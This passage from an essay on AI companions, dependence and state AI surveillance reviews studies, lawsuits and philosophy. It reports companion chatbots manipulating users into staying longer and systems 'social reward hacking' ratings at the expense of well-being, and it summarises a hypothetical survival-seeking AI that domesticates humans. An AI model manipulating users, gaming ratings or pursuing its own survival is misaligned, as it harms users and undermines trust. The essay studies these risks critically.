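| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

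Curiosity and anger explained why people stayed longer, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An extra minute and a half is a small harm. In a further experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app, and needy and coercive language damaged the company most. Customers may therefore punish a company for the crudest manipulation, but they are less likely to punish it for promising one more thing, which kept people longest and annoyed very few.

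### The lawsuits and the sale of Character.AI

The most serious allegations concern children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, describes the breakdown as closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In 2026 the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, so those cases ended without a ruling on whether the allegations were true. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small percentage of users told an AI companion about a mental health crisis and often received inadequate or even potentially harmful replies.

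Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company backed by an investment firm, won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models. Character.AI puts the winning bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this is cash. A court hearing is due later in December. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

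Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of users' data, which they say includes intimate chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18.

Courts and regulators did act against this company, so it was not "unchecked" in the sense the argument about catastrophe requires. But the app will continue under a new owner, and the records of people's most private conversations were among the assets for sale. Users can also lose a companion because a company changes its software, which doesn't happen with a human friend. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, some users reported something like grief, as De Freitas and colleagues note.

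### Present wishes and needs over time

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should judge a companion by its effect on a person over time. A high rating may mean only that the user has learned to want what the companion provides. The paper calls it "social reward hacking" when a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings even though this harms the user's long-term well-being.

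One proposed standard for AI companions is the three needs of self-determination theory, which are relatedness, competence and autonomy. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother and wants to hear that he was right. A companion that served his present wish would agree with him. A companion that also considered his need for relatedness might ask how his brother saw the quarrel, and he might give it a lower rating that evening. To protect his competence, it might sometimes hold back help so that he learned to manage alone. To protect his autonomy, it would have to leave him able to make his own choices, free of its influence.

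Needs are more stable than preferences, so aiming at them has an advantage over the rules that Carroll and colleagues examined. But some people are better off avoiding a brother, and the chatbot has only the user's account. A company that overrides what its customers want in order to meet their needs may also be accused of paternalism. Kirk and colleagues treat these trade-offs as open questions and suggest that an AI should help a person change only if the person seeks that help.

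A developer could easily try part of the proposal by collecting ratings after twenty sessions instead of one, and asking users at the same time whether they were seeing more or less of their friends. In the British trial, ratings from the first conversation greatly overstated how much more engaging people would find a warm model after a month.

### When there is nobody else

Comparing an AI companion with a good friend is unfair to people who have no such friend. For someone who is housebound or recently widowed, the realistic alternative may be television. A companion costs little, requires no travel and lets a widow tell the same story about her husband every night. De Freitas and colleagues point out that programmes run by people are hard to extend to those who live in remote areas or have limited mobility. Some Replika users have credited it with helping them through suicidal thoughts,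 and some participants in Huang and colleagues' study used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations with other people.

The fear of addiction may also be exaggerated. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

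This is a strong case against banning companions for adults. The trials described here do little to refute it, because they mostly recruited students or the general public and did not test bereaved or disabled people separately. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) offers some evidence against it, reporting lower well-being among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. But this is a correlation, and it may arise because people with few friends and serious troubles have the most reason to seek support.

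The case is weaker in assuming that the only alternative to an AI companion is no company at all. The stranger in the Canadian trial communicated by text message, which would suit many people who cannot leave home. De Freitas and colleagues also cite a programme in which trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and reduced their loneliness within a month. Somebody has to organise and pay for such calls. If a care service cancels them because an AI companion is cheaper, the companion will look better only because the alternative has got worse.

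### From lonely users to a lonelier society

Dependence on AI companions would harm society, and not only the dependent users, if it left the population with fewer friendships, families or associations. That would happen only if many people spent time with AI that they would otherwise have spent with other people, and did not make up the loss elsewhere. Time with a chatbot may instead replace time spent watching television.

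Everyday AI assistants could reduce the time people spend together more than AI companions do, even though hardly anyone uses them as friends. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9 per cent of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 adults each spend ten hours a week with other people. If 8 per cent of them use companions and each gives up one of those hours, the town loses 80 of its 10,000 hours, or 0.8 per cent. If 80 per cent use an ordinary assistant and each gives up half an hour, it loses 400 hours, or 4 per cent. The 8 per cent comes from a survey, but the other figures in this example are assumed.

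When AI companions take up time that people would have spent with friends or family, the friends and family lose that time too. If a woman stops calling her sister, the sister loses those conversations even if she has never used AI. Associations may be even more fragile, because a choir that loses four regular singers may have to close, leaving the remaining singers without one.

None of the studies described here measured friendships, marriages or club membership across a whole population. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closest, but it changed the habits of scattered individuals whose friends and colleagues mostly kept using AI. If a community gave up AI together, the gain in human contact could be larger, because everyone would have more reason to ask each other for help. Researchers could test this by randomising entire schools or workplaces, or by surveying a large sample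 of people every year about their friends and clubs. It will become harder to recruit a comparison group that has never used AI.

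## Changing what people want instead of meeting their needs

People who see less of their friends may eventually stop missing them. Premise 4 concerns this stage, in which people no longer notice what they lack or no longer object to it. A person who complains of loneliness will stop if they find company, but also if they stop wanting it. Writers worried about the second outcome long before chatbots existed, though most imagined a government causing it on purpose. Training an AI system could also cause it by accident, because training can reward the system for changing what its users want.

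### Huxley's contented citizens

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) describes a world state whose citizens grow in bottles, absorb their opinions while asleep and take a drug called soma when anything upsets them. Mustapha Mond, one of the state's Controllers, defends it to John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation, by saying that people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

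The state provides substitutes for some needs and suppresses the desire to meet others. Citizens undergo a compulsory monthly treatment that floods their bodies with adrenaline to give them the benefits of fear and rage without any danger. The state also conditions the lowest caste to enjoy dull work.

But Mond doesn't believe that conditioning removes every need. When the state tried a four-hour working day in Ireland, people became restless and took more soma. So the state leaves thousands of labour-saving inventions unused and keeps a third of the population on the land. It also sends people who become too independent to live on islands with others like them, which it would not need to do if conditioning worked perfectly. Huxley evidently thought that keeping people content would take constant management, though a novel is not evidence that it would.

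In a foreword he added in 1946, Huxley wrote that this society might arrive within a century, not in the 600 years he had first imagined. He argued that an efficient dictatorship would not need firing squads, because its subjects would "love their servitude". It would need economic security and four inventions: better techniques of suggestion, a science of matching people to jobs, a drug more pleasant and less harmful than alcohol, and a system of eugenics. He also regretted giving John only two choices, the world state and a primitive village. If he rewrote the book, he would add a community of exiles who used technology for their own purposes.

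*Brave New World Revisited* (1958) describes a milder danger. In a passage that The American Culture quotes, Huxley complains that earlier thinkers overlooked people's "almost infinite appetite for distractions". Distraction fits social media feeds and chatbots better than bottle-grown embryos and sleep-teaching do. The danger is milder because distracted people keep their old wants and may return to them when the entertainment stops.

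### Kaczynski's argument

The best-known argument that technological society will change people to fit it is in Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995). Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, carried out a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995 that killed three people and injured 23, or 24 by the FBI's count. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the Unabomber Was Arrested* names the dead as Hugh Scrutton, a computer store owner; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, a timber lobbyist. The Washington Post printed the manifesto after Kaczynski threatened to send another bomb if no newspaper published it.

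Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, makes the case for examining the argument anyway. The manifesto is already famous, and people who find it attractive are more likely to change their minds if somebody shows them where it goes wrong. The part that bears on premise 4 has six steps:

1. People need to set goals that take effort, work towards them with some independence and reach at least some of them. Kaczynski calls this the "power process".
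2. Industrial society provides food and shelter in return for little more than obedience, and puts many other important things beyond any individual's control.
3. People invent goals to fill the gap, such as sport, science or getting rich, but these "surrogate activities" don't fully satisfy them.
4. The result is boredom, depression and rebellion, which threaten the system.
5. Changing people, through drugs, propaganda or genetic engineering, is easier than changing the system, and each change looks like a kindness when it arrives.
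6. People will therefore end up contented but no longer free.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the argument to many technologists. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had found a passage from the manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In one of its scenarios, which is close to the story Krook tells, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines make better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. In another, a kindly elite keeps everyone comfortable and offers "treatment" to anyone who is dissatisfied, so people may be happy but have "the status of domestic animals".

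Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, and one of them had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter. But he saw "some merit in the reasoning" of the passage. Joy's essay is more concerned with the danger of machines and organisms that could copy themselves out of control, so it does little to support the claim about contentment. In it, Joy recalls asking Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about the prospect of people merging with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seems to have been at peace with this, but under premise 4, getting used to a loss is part of the danger.

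### Do people need to struggle?

Kaczynski's evidence for the power process is mostly anecdotal. He observes that aristocrats with nothing to do often became bored and decadent, and he blames many modern troubles, from sleep disorders to child abuse, largely on a single cause that he never measures. He also concedes that some people need little autonomy, so the need is not universal.

Self-determination theory offers better support for part of the claim. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 1,000 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt autonomous, competent and close to others tended to have greater well-being, even if they did not particularly want these things. The study is correlational, but it suggests that directing one's own life and being good at something matter for well-being in very different cultures. It doesn't suggest that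 people need hardship, or that the goal has to be survival. The theory also treats close relationships as equal in importance to autonomy and competence, whereas Kaczynski treats the breakdown of communities as a secondary problem.

Studies of people who suddenly stop needing to work give mixed results. In the 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books even though they had more time to read. But they had become poor. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives even over a decade later, though most winners keep working. Neither study covered people who had lasting security but nothing that anyone needed them to do.

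Step 3 is even weaker. Kaczynski illustrates his test for surrogate activities with the Japanese emperor Hirohito, who became a distinguished marine biologist. If Hirohito had been obliged to spend his days getting food and shelter through varied and interesting work, he presumably would not have felt deprived by knowing nothing about sea creatures. Kaczynski therefore concludes that marine biology was a surrogate activity.

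The test shows only that something else could have replaced marine biology. If a woman had grown up in another town, she would have different friends and wouldn't miss her current ones, but that doesn't make her current friendships fake. Kaczynski adds that people absorbed in such activities are never satisfied, since the runner always wants to run further. But he doesn't count this against hunting, even though a hunter who has eaten today must hunt again next week.

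According to self-determination theory, sport and art can meet the needs for competence and autonomy if people choose them freely and can become good at them. They may also bring people together. But often nobody depends on the result of a hobby. A nurse whose patients no longer need her might learn to play the violin well and still miss being needed. This loss is narrower and more believable than the one Kaczynski describes.

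Moen finds a deeper fault in how Kaczynski judges good and bad. Kaczynski acknowledges that disease threatened people in pre-industrial societies, but says they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault. He doesn't consider that people today might be stoical about bureaucracy or pollution. He also leaves out the benefits of technology, including a global life expectancy that has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen concludes that these standards bias the comparison against modern society, and that Kaczynski never defends them.

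Moen thinks two of Kaczynski's worries are valid. Nobody can predict the long-term effects of a new technology, and competition pushes people to use it before anyone has worked out how to regulate it. Neither worry depends on his idea of a power process or justifies violence.

Kaczynski's main example of changing people in step 5 is antidepressants, which he thinks help people tolerate conditions they would otherwise find intolerable. The example works poorly because depression makes people passive, so someone who recovers may be more able to leave a bad job or protest against it. His more interesting suggestion is that relief can make conditions worse. If most people took a drug that reduced stress, employers could demand more, and those who didn't take it would struggle to keep up. An AI companion could have a similar effect if it made loneliness bearable enough for a care service to cut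 its visits. It is still a guess that such effects would produce a whole population that wants nothing better. Some of Kaczynski's other forecasts have held up poorly. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, pointed out after his death in 2023 that more people had jobs than ever before, although he had predicted a growing surplus of workers.

### The comparison with domestic animals

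Pessimists Archive suggests that Kaczynski may have taken the image of domestic animals from Samuel Butler, who attacked intelligent machines in 1863. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* offers a recent version, arguing that human domestication is far more likely than extinction. On this account, an AI system that wanted to survive would need people to pay the server bills and stop squirrels from chewing through the cables. It would therefore reward loyal humans, somewhat as people turned wolves into companions. The article concedes that dependency is subjective. Its author can justify hours on social media as learning from famous people, while his children see their father staring at a piece of plastic and glass.

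Unlike domestication, using an AI assistant doesn't change what the next generation inherits. In an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes, and after several generations the young foxes sought out human company. AI companies don't decide who has children. A baby born to even the most dependent parents would still have ordinary human needs and would have to learn dependence. Parents can pass on habits, but each generation has a new chance to break them, which makes it harder to keep people permanently content. Huxley and Kaczynski both saw this difficulty and added biological engineering to their forecasts.

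People also domesticate animals to get something from them, such as wool or protection, but the argument about AI predicts that companies and governments will stop needing people. The Mercatus Center's reason for keeping humans around would no longer apply once robots could repair the cables.

A further problem is that breeding has given dogs different needs from wolves, as well as different behaviour, and a good home can meet those needs. If AI domesticated people in the same way, they would no longer have the needs that AI is accused of neglecting. The more plausible danger is that AI will change what people want while their needs stay the same.

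### Is a contented person harmed?

In Huxley's novel, John suggests that pleasant vices have degraded the typical citizen. Mond asks, "Degrade him from what position?" By the world state's standards, a happy, hard-working consumer is perfect, and Mond sees no reason to accept any other standard.

The elderly man in the earlier example poses the same problem on a smaller scale. After a year with an AI companion, he finds his sister tiresome and no longer wants to see her. If he sincerely feels fine, whether he has been harmed depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers usually give one of three answers.

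According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain count, so the man is no worse off if he feels as good as he would have with his sister. A hedonist can still worry that she would have made him happier, or that his happiness depends on a company that might close.

According to desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. In the simplest version, the man's life is going very well. Many defenders count only the desires he would have if he were well informed, so they would ask whether he would still prefer the companion if he understood how it had changed him. But his answer might change along with his wants, so the problem of which wants should count would remain.

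Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and autonomy, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, the man has lost something valuable. The list is hard to justify, however. Doyal and Gough's theory of need partly avoids this problem because it includes only what people require to take part in society at all.

The argument about catastrophe therefore depends on either an objective theory of well-being or a demanding version of the desire theory. A hedonist could accept all of the argument's predictions and still deny that a permanently happy, dependent population would be a catastrophe.

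### Wants that adapt to circumstances

People's wants often shrink to fit their circumstances, which is some reason to doubt that contented people have what they need. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguishes this unconscious adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a monk might. The elderly man resembles the fox in that his wishes changed without his noticing. Unlike the fox, though, he could still have had what he stopped wanting, since he could telephone his sister at any time. His case is closer to manipulation because an easier substitute changed his wants, possibly one that earned more money as they changed.

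In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half the widowers described it as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows were generally more deprived. Amartya Sen, who cites the survey, concluded that people who have suffered long deprivation learn not to complain, so their satisfaction is a bad measure of how they are doing.

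Martha Nussbaum describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. At first they did not seem angry, because they knew no other way to live. After a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation, they began demanding water, electricity and visits from a health worker. This supports premise 4, since the women had not protested against a serious lack. But it suggests that the effect can be reversed, at least when people can still compare their lives with something better and an institution wants to hear from them.

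Krook also makes a harsher comparison, to the "happy slave." The pro-slavery writer George Fitzhugh called the slaves of the American South the happiest people in the world. Krook counters him by quoting Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook also mentions Stockholm syndrome, in which captives become attached to their captors, as a reason to doubt happiness in captivity.

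Douglass's testimony strongly undercuts Fitzhugh, because it shows that observers who heard slaves singing had mistaken misery for joy. But it doesn't show that happiness without freedom would be false. Enslaved people also ran away and rebelled, so their history is a poor example of a population that had stopped objecting. It is more useful as a warning against believing reports of contentment from those who profit from it, such as a satisfaction survey by a company that sells AI companions.

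Krook has another argument, which gives even a contented user a reason to object. He cites the idea that a free person is not subject to another's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the master could become cruel tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. In the same way, a user who cannot manage without an assistant is subject to the power of whoever controls it, even if its advice has been excellent so far. A real ability to leave, or to hold the company to account, would reduce the danger.

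### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the standard objection to hedonism. The machine could make someone feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse a lifetime in it. If he was right, people seem to care about actually doing things, not only about how their lives feel.

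Later experiments suggest that part of this reluctance is attachment to the life people already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could now return to reality:

| What participants learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
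| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued reality above everything, nearly all of the first group should have left, but almost half stayed. If they cared only about pleasure, most of the third group probably should have left, since life as a rich artist sounds pleasant. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84 per cent of participants refused the machine in the usual version. But when they judged what was best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in one, a slight majority chose the machine.

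These were small studies of imaginary choices, and they weaken Nozick's argument without refuting it. Many people still chose an unknown real life over a familiar simulated one. The machine is also an imperfect model of dependence on AI, because a dependent person still lives and eats in the real world. They may lack the ability to run their own life, which the experiments did not test separately.

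Readers today may recoil from Huxley's world partly because it is unlike their own, and people born into a dependent society might defend it because it is familiar. If so, neither reaction is strong evidence of whether such a society is good for the people in it.

### Choosing to depend on others

People often hand over decisions for good reasons. A patient lets a surgeon choose the technique, and a busy mother might let an assistant manage her savings to have more time with her children. Both keep their autonomy if they know roughly what they are giving up and can take it back. Someone could even prefer a quiet life with few decisions after careful thought. Treating all of these people as victims would show little respect for their choices.

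Declaring other people's contentment false is also dangerous. In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what a person's "real" self wants can bully the actual person in its name. The safest response is probably to widen people's options and see what they choose, as happened with the women in Andhra Pradesh. The elderly man's care service could arrange a few visits from his sister, without taking the companion away, and then ask him again. If he still preferred the companion, the case for interfering would be much weaker. This approach is harder when the system has changed what a person is willing to try, because the man might then refuse the visits.

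Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks whether life could still be good if nobody needed to do anything. He imagines a "solved world" where machines do every job better than people, including shopping and much of raising children, and people can alter their moods and abilities directly. Even exercise would be unnecessary if a treatment could keep everyone fit.

Bostrom replies that such lives could still contain great pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole by hitting it with a club. A robot that dropped the ball in would not help them. People still play chess even though computers beat every human champion. Other purposes could come from traditions and relationships. For example, a daughter who promised her father that she would tend his garden herself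 could not keep that promise by having a machine do it.

Kaczynski dismissed these artificial purposes as surrogate activities, but Bostrom's defence of them is more convincing. It undermines the idea that people must struggle for survival to live well. However, Bostrom's solved world assumes that humanity has already dealt with the political problems of advanced technology, so that people share in its benefits. A society could be just as comfortable while its members had no say in how it was run and no way to change it if they stopped being content.

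## How governments can use AI to manage populations

Governments can weaken people's autonomy on purpose, whereas companies mostly do so as a by-product of selling something. Governments can also arrest people, close borders and decide who may work. Deliberate control usually takes four steps: the government collects data on everyone, predicts who may resist, makes access to work, travel, schooling or benefits depend on compliance, and shapes what people read and hear.

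Dictatorships controlled their populations before AI existed, but they needed many people to do it. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. AI matters mainly because it could do much of their work, so a government could have the same control with far fewer people.

### Watching everyone

Governments can collect more camera footage than people have time to watch. Facial recognition solves part of that problem, and language models can do the same for messages and reports. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district that was connected to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. A local platform that feeds into it must raise an alarm when a crowd gathers. The Chinese government is also paying for language models in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority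 languages so that it can monitor what people say in those languages. Companies have little commercial reason to build these models. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate what such systems can do.

Governments can collect this data more easily because people need contact with each other, and the phone someone uses to reach their family also reveals their location. According to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Iranian authorities cut most Iranians off from the internet for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country. By May 2026, phone companies were selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price, and customers had to consent to surveillance to get it.

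*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether surveillance reduces protest. It combines news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

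The places with the most unrest buy the most AI, so comparing them with calmer places would not show what the AI does. The researchers instead used the weather, which the police don't control. Some weather conditions make protests more likely, especially on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. The researchers checked whether these conditions led to less unrest where the police had already bought more AI.

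An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of the weather on the number of incidents by about a quarter. If the weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, a police force with that much more AI could expect about six. An extra standard deviation of AI and cameras combined reduced the effect by about half. Cameras had no such effect without AI to interpret their pictures. Neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that the quieter places were simply better run.

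This is good evidence that facial recognition helps a government suppress protest, but it doesn't show that AI prevents a quarter of all protests in China. The estimate covers only unrest that varies with the weather, and it is only borderline statistically significant in the simplest version of the analysis. Beraja and colleagues do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

The same research found that repression also helped the AI industry grow. Two years after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for shops and other commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's spending on control can improve the tools available to other governments.

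### Predicting who may resist

The best-documented attempt at prediction is in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags people as suspicious. Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officials to the platform and found that the authorities recorded people's blood type, electricity use and "religious atmosphere", among many other things. They paid particular attention to 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using a smartphone or did not socialise with their neighbours. They also considered it suspicious to have any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, on a phone.

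The platform also treated people as suspicious because of their ties to others, such as traveling with someone on a police watch list or being related to someone who had recently got a new phone number. A system like this gives people a reason to avoid anyone in trouble, who then loses companionship as well as freedom.

According to a leaked police bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as training centres that prevent terrorism. An expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents judged the documents genuine. A later Human Rights Watch analysis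 of a list of detainees from Aksu, reported by IFEX, suggests that the authorities detained the vast majority of flagged people for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

The software was only partly responsible for who was detained. According to the English text of the bulletin in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), officials in Hotan detained or interned about 92 per cent of the people flagged there, compared with about 32 per cent in Kezhou. The same platform produced both lists, so local officials probably had a great deal of influence over what happened next. Many of the triggers that Human Rights Watch found were also simple rules, such as whether the person buying petrol owned the car, and police still searched phones by hand. Xinjiang is stronger evidence of what a government will do with a machine-made list of suspects than of machines' ability to identify dissidents.

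### Why an inaccurate test can still produce obedience

Predicting dissent is difficult even with a very good test, because dissidents are rare. Suppose a region has 10 million people, 10,000 of them dissidents, and the police have a test that is right for 99 per cent of dissidents and 99 per cent of everyone else. The test flags 9,900 dissidents, but it also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990,000 people, which is 99,900. Only about 9 per cent of the people flagged are dissidents.

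| Accuracy of the test | Dissidents flagged | Others flagged | Dissidents as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 999,000 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 9,990 | 50% |

A hospital would not operate on patients based on a test that was wrong about 91 per cent of the people it flagged. A police force may care much less about such errors, because the innocent people it detains suffer most of the harm and may have no court that will hear their case.

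Although the test flags many innocent people, it can still give a woman who is considering becoming a dissident a strong reason to obey. The chance that the police will flag her is 99 per cent if she becomes one and 1 per cent if she stays out of politics.

False alarms may even increase the pressure, because people who don't know what counts as suspicious have to avoid anything unusual. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, told ICIJ that part of the fear is that "you don't know when you're not OK". But if the police flagged half of all loyal citizens, loyalty would offer little protection, and some people might decide they had nothing to lose by resisting.

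People's obedience depends on what they believe a surveillance system can do, so a government could gain obedience by exaggerating the abilities of a poor one. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes the Chinese government as routinely overstating its surveillance abilities. Police smart glasses could identify only people who stood still for several seconds. Billboards that displayed jaywalkers' faces supposedly used facial recognition, but they relied on staff who sorted through photographs. These tools have probably improved since 2019.

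Officials can face the same pressure as citizens. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions of the Xinjiang platform wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow it without question. In Shanghai, a newer system recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient has to explain why and fill in an approval form, while accepting the recommendation takes no extra work. The automation bias found among paid volunteers would be much stronger in an official whose career was at stake.

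### Making ordinary life depend on compliance

Once a government has sorted people by risk, it can attach conditions to things they need. In Xinjiang, the platform and some checkpoints together limited how far people could travel, depending on how threatening they seemed to the authorities. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping centre a week after his release from detention. The police advised him to avoid public places. When he asked whether he should just stay at home, they said that was better than being detained again.

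Automatic checks make such restrictions easy to enforce. A gate connected to a database can check everyone who passes, whereas a guard can check only so many faces and might let a neighbour through as a favour. Changing one entry in the database can bar a person at every connected gate.

Under the camps' leaked operations manual, which ICIJ published, detainees earned points for "ideological transformation", study and discipline. These points helped decide whether they could contact relatives and when they could leave. The manual also instructed officials to find work for people who completed their training and to monitor them for a year. Guards could count these points without AI, but AI could make it possible to run a similar scheme outside the camps, where there are too many people for guards to watch.

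China's social credit system is the usual example of such a scheme. In 2022, Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies described it as a patchwork of government records and blacklists that used little advanced technology and mainly concerned companies and people who had ignored court orders. He explained that it had no national score for every citizen, contrary to what popular accounts often suggest. People on the list of court defaulters could not buy plane or high-speed train tickets, or send their children to expensive private schools. According to the Associated Press, the authorities blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets in 2018. The system shows that a government can put pressure on people on a large scale by restricting travel and schooling, but it is poor evidence that AI already grades a whole population for loyalty.

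### Shaping what people read and hear

The last step threatens critical autonomy, because people can hardly question their society's rules if they never hear of an alternative.

Censorship used to require a person to read each suspicious post. Chinese companies now use AI to scan text, images and video and delete banned material within seconds. The law makes every platform police its own users, so Tencent and Baidu sell censorship tools to smaller companies. China also builds censorship into its language models. Ryan and colleagues report that a 2025 national standard requires developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In Semafor's *China using AI for censorship and surveillance* (2025), the China analyst Bill Bishop describes a shift by the authorities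 towards treating AI as a "functional instrument of social control".

People still do some of the censorship. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found employers asking for "political acumen", because software struggled with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party considered sensitive. The most common salary was only 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). The censors' decisions help train the software. Newer models understand jokes and hints better, so this limit may not last.

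Controlling the press at home can also affect chatbots that foreign companies build. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 37 countries in which one language dominates. They asked commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured the government compared with those in English. In countries with a very free press, the language made little difference.

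A correlation between countries does not establish a cause, so the researchers looked for one in China. In a large public collection of training text, 3.1 million Chinese documents closely matched material that the state had written or coordinated, about 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then gave Llama 2, an old open model, extra training on 6,400 such documents. In nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the government. After extra training on state media, the model's description of China changed from an autocracy to a democracy.

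Waight and colleagues also asked nine people to compare answers from commercial models without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75 per cent of the time. The models in the original study are now obsolete, but the researchers repeated the work with newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports the same pattern in 38 countries for GPT-5.5, which has also since been surpassed.

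Chatbots also cite a country's state-controlled media more often when asked questions in its national language than in English. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 16 countries and found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of citations to the outlets studied when questions were in the national language, compared with 6.0 per cent when they were in English.

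These findings matter because a foreign chatbot might otherwise offer a way around censorship. They don't show that anybody's opinion changed, and Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments influenced the models deliberately, though governments now have a reason to try. Some already use language models to write posts under false identities, so far with little visible effect. Propaganda probably works better at home, where a government can remove the replies.

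### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states softened or collapsed for two main reasons. Leaders such as Stalin and Mao died, and their successors were less committed to the system. People inside these states could also see that freer countries were doing better. Caplan argues that technology could remove the first weakness by lengthening leaders' lives or helping them choose loyal successors, and that a world government would remove the second because no freer country would be left to envy or flee to.

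Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered his guess to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remained. No data could confirm these numbers, but they show how much his argument depends on rival states disappearing, which surveillance at home would not bring about.

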